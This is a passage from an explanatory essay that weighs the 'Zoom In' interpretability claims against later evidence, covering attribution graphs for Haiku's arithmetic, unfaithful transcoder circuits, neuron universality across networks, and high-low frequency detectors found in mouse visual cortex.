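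Agreement half the time is not enough to explain a particular answer. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add "error nodes", which restore whatever the latents missed at each point. They also hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones. The patched model then gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is not evidence that the model consists of features, because the error nodes would correct the output however poor the latents were.

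The result is a graph in which each connection has a strength:

strength = activation of the earlier latent × weight between the two latents

The strengths of the connections into a latent add up to its value before its activation function. About a hundred latents are active at each token, so the full graph is far too large to read. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and the researchers group the nodes by hand.

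One example is how Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some latents deal only with the last digits, 6 and 9, and lead to latents for sums that end in 5. Others deal with the rough size of the two numbers and lead to a sum near 92. Together they give 95.

Ameisen and colleagues can also explain why the model needs an intermediate step. Before its activation function, a latent that reads two numbers directly gets one contribution from each. If *f*(*x*, *y*) is the total for *x* + *y*, then

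*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4)

because both sides add up the same four contributions. A latent that fires whenever the sum is 5 needs both terms on the left to be positive (taking zero as the threshold). At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the latent also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which is wrong. No latent can detect a sum in a single step, and the model does have latents in between that respond to particular pairs, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. This is the sort of mathematical reasoning that the 2020 essay hoped small circuits would allow.

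The researchers then tested these circuits by intervening on them, which nobody reported doing with the dog head circuit. When they reversed the activations of the latents for numbers ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9 in the last place. When they reversed the latents for 9, it answered 91, although the same reasoning would give 92. Across their prompts, they found that the effects of such interventions generally matched the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations.

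### What the graphs leave out

The error nodes have no inputs, so the graph doesn't show where they come from. According to a forum post, *what is the functional role of sae errors*, they often carry a non-trivial share of the causal influence, especially on complex, rare or unusual prompts. Nobody has yet shown that this part of the computation consists of features, as claim 1 would require. It might contain features that a larger dictionary would capture, or something that isn't made of features.

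The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular words, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. In one prompt, the model was given the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and had to complete its acronym from the first letter. The word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mattered mainly by directing the model's attention, which their method can't show.

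The dictionary may also describe a different computation from the one the model performs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy model whose real circuit is known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which the usual sparsity penalties favour. For example, a model might get from Dallas to Texas in one layer and from Texas to Austin in a later one. A cross-layer latent for Dallas can write to both layers at once, so no latent for Texas has to be active. The output is still right and the penalty is lower, but the graph omits the Texas step. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

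Even without a dictionary, there may be no single right circuit. Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate explanation in toy models small enough to allow it, and found that several structurally different circuits could all pass the usual tests.

Claim 2 also says that weights connect features, and in InceptionV1 researchers could often read a connection straight from the weights. In a language model the weights alone can mislead, because a connection between features also depends on the data. Millions of latents read from and write to the same residual stream, so almost any two of them have some weight between them, and that weight can be large even if the two are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest weights of a latent for naming a game, many led to latents with no clear relation to games. The list made more sense once they accounted for how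 often the latents were active together, although some connections then ranked high despite tiny weights.

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have worked together to replicate and extend the approach, and they describe the results on Neuronpedia, an interpretability website. So claim 2 has survived in a weaker form. People can trace and partly test a circuit for one prompt, but some of the model's computation remains unexplained. Keeping claim 2 has also meant changing claim 1, because the nodes in most of these circuits are directions learned by a second network.

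### Do different networks learn the same features?

Olah and colleagues admitted that their evidence for their third claim, universality, was only anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image classifiers: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also found a couple of low-level features in networks trained to recognise scenes instead of ImageNet's objects.

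Zoom In discussed earlier work in which neurons in different networks had highly correlated activations, but did not treat this as settling whether the networks had learned the same features. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would be highly correlated and still be different features. Suppose 100 of 1,000 image patches show fur, 80 of those also show a dog's body, and no patch shows a dog's body without fur. Two perfect detectors, each giving 1 or 0, would have a correlation of 0.88. The essay therefore called for researchers to characterise several features carefully, show that the same features form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

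*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) comes closest to meeting this standard. It found single neurons acting as these detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In each network, the detectors together covered all orientations. The weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3 showed that the detectors combined a high-frequency component with a low-frequency one in nearly symmetrical patterns, as in InceptionV1. An AlexNet trained on scenes also had candidate detectors for three orientations.

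This is good evidence that one feature and its circuit recur, but it can't show how much else the networks share, because the team knew what it was looking for. The networks are also all convolutional and build up from small patches to larger ones, so it isn't very surprising that they learn similar early features.

Testing universality requires comparing whole networks. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained copies of an AlexNet-style network that differed only in their random starting weights, then matched neurons by the correlation of their activations. Some neurons had a close counterpart in every copy and others had none. Often a small group of neurons in one copy covered the same subspace as a group in another, although the individual neurons didn't match. If only the group recurs, the single neuron is a doubtful candidate for the fundamental unit. A decade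 later, Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern in sparse autoencoders, where individual latents changed between training runs but the subspaces containing them did not.

In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) compared eight models that differed much more: one classifier, three models trained without labels, one trained on captions and three that generate images. They passed the same generated images through the models and looked for neurons that responded in the same places, keeping pairs in which each neuron was among the other's best matches. Some neurons matched across models with different designs and training tasks, and many of these corresponded to recognisable things. Because the search kept only the matches, it shows that shared neurons exist but not that they are typical.

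In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured what proportion of neurons recur across five GPT-2 models trained from different random starts. They ran 100 million tokens of text through the models and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the others. They counted a neuron as universal if its best matches had correlations at least 0.5 higher, on average, than a baseline of randomly rotated neurons. Only 1–5% of neurons qualified, and most of those had a clear meaning, such as a particular letter or a grammatical role.

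At least 95% of the neurons had no good counterpart in a model that differed only in its random initialization, which is evidence against the idea that single neurons are the units of language models. It is weaker evidence against the idea that directions are the units. Suppose that features A, B and C each occur in 1% of the text and never occur together. One model has a neuron for A and B, and another has a neuron for A and C. These two neurons have a correlation of 0.49, which is too low to count as a good match, even if both models represent all three features perfectly across their other neurons. If superposition mixes features differently in each model, we should expect few shared neurons even if the features are universal.

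Sparse autoencoders let researchers compare directions instead. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained them on a transformer and on Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention. They matched latents by their activations on the same text and found that most had a similar latent in the other model. They also found that the circuits the two models use to continue a repeated sequence have the same structure, except that Mamba stores the information about a token one position later. Claim 3 is about "analogous" circuits, and the word fits these two well.

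*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan et al., 2025) trained a single dictionary on several vision models at once. The dictionary had to reconstruct each model's activations from latents computed from another model's activations. The shared latents represented features ranging from colours and textures to parts of objects. Because this training rewards latents that work for every model, it is better at finding shared features than at estimating how many features are shared.

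Two dictionaries for the same layer of one model can disagree about most of their latents, so a low overlap between two models might reflect the method's instability rather than a difference between the models. A high overlap is more informative, but latents matched by correlation may still be different features. Zoom In warned of this problem, using the example of a fur detector and a dog detector. Few studies have compared the weights around matched latents as closely as the work on high-low frequency detectors did.

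### High-low frequency detectors in mice

Zoom In also suggested testing universality by looking in brains for features that were known in artificial networks but not in biology. Finding one, according to the essay, would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had proposed high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

A likely match first appeared in a 2023 preprint, later published as *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 5,100 ImageNet photographs to awake mice and recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images. They trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response. They then used the network to create 20 images per neuron that should all excite the neuron strongly but look as different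 from one another as possible, much as *Feature Visualization* does with its diversity term. When shown to the same mice, these images produced on average 75% of the response to the neuron's single best image, fairly close to the predicted 85%.

For many neurons, the 20 images had one part that could contain any piece of a certain texture and another that had to contain a fixed pattern. In about 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the textured part had finer detail than the fixed part. When the researchers gave the predictive network artificial images made of stripes, 99.1% of the neurons preferred an image with a boundary. The preferred boundary was a change in fineness alone for 39.2% of the neurons, a change in the angle of the stripes alone for 21.6%, and a change in both for 38.3%.

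Ding and colleagues point out the close parallel with high-low frequency detectors, and suggest that brains and artificial networks may share this way of finding boundaries. In both cases, a single unit responds to fine detail on one side and coarser content on the other.

The match isn't exact, however. InceptionV1's detectors combine their two sides almost symmetrically, while the mouse neurons depend mostly on the texture. Blanking out the fixed part left 74% of the neurons' response, and blanking out the textured part left only 33%. Replacing the fixed part with random pieces of photographs cut the response to 55%, so the neurons also depend on a particular pattern there, whereas a high-low frequency detector responds to smoothness in general on that side. Many of the mouse neurons are also as sensitive to angle as to fineness.

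The paper argues for the comparison in its discussion section. An earlier version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), states in its abstract that similar patterns strongly excite certain units in artificial networks, but the published abstract omits this. A more direct test would be to show the mouse neurons' preferred images to InceptionV1's fifteen detectors, and the detectors' preferred images to the mice.

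A convolutional network helped to create the images, so they might reflect the network's own biases rather than what the mouse neurons respond to. The researchers guarded against this fairly well. They applied the same procedure to simulated cells of the two classical types, and most of those responded most strongly to plain stripes with no boundary. They also got similar images with a different network design. The real neurons responded to the two-part images at 86% of the level for the original 20 images, compared with 31% for images filled with a single texture. The results with striped boundaries are less certain because they come only from the predictive network.

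Zoom In's prediction also didn't specify which animal or brain area would have high-low frequency detectors, or how closely they had to match. The idea wasn't entirely new to biology, since psychologists had known since the 1980s that people tend to see the more finely detailed region as the object. And Zoom In thanks one of the mouse paper's authors, Sophia Sanborn, for discussing links to neuroscience. Still, the mouse researchers didn't build high-low frequency detectors into their search. They searched only for varied images that strongly excited the neurons, and the two-part structure emerged from that, which makes the result much more persuasive than if they had gone looking for such neurons.

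For claim 1, the mouse result makes it harder to dismiss high-low frequency detectors as a quirk of one network or of the people who studied it. It doesn't show that the detectors are units rather than points on a scale. The researchers measured how much the images that excite a neuron can vary, and the mouse neurons fell along a continuous range, with the classical types at the two ends.

It also doesn't show that mice build the feature as InceptionV1 does, from inputs with no orientation. Ding and colleagues studied the wiring using a dataset that combines recordings with a map of synapses. They found that neurons tolerate slightly more variation than the neurons that feed them, as one would expect if the cortex combines simpler cases into more general ones. But their sample had only 19 input neurons, too few to trace the several inputs that converge on one two-part neuron.
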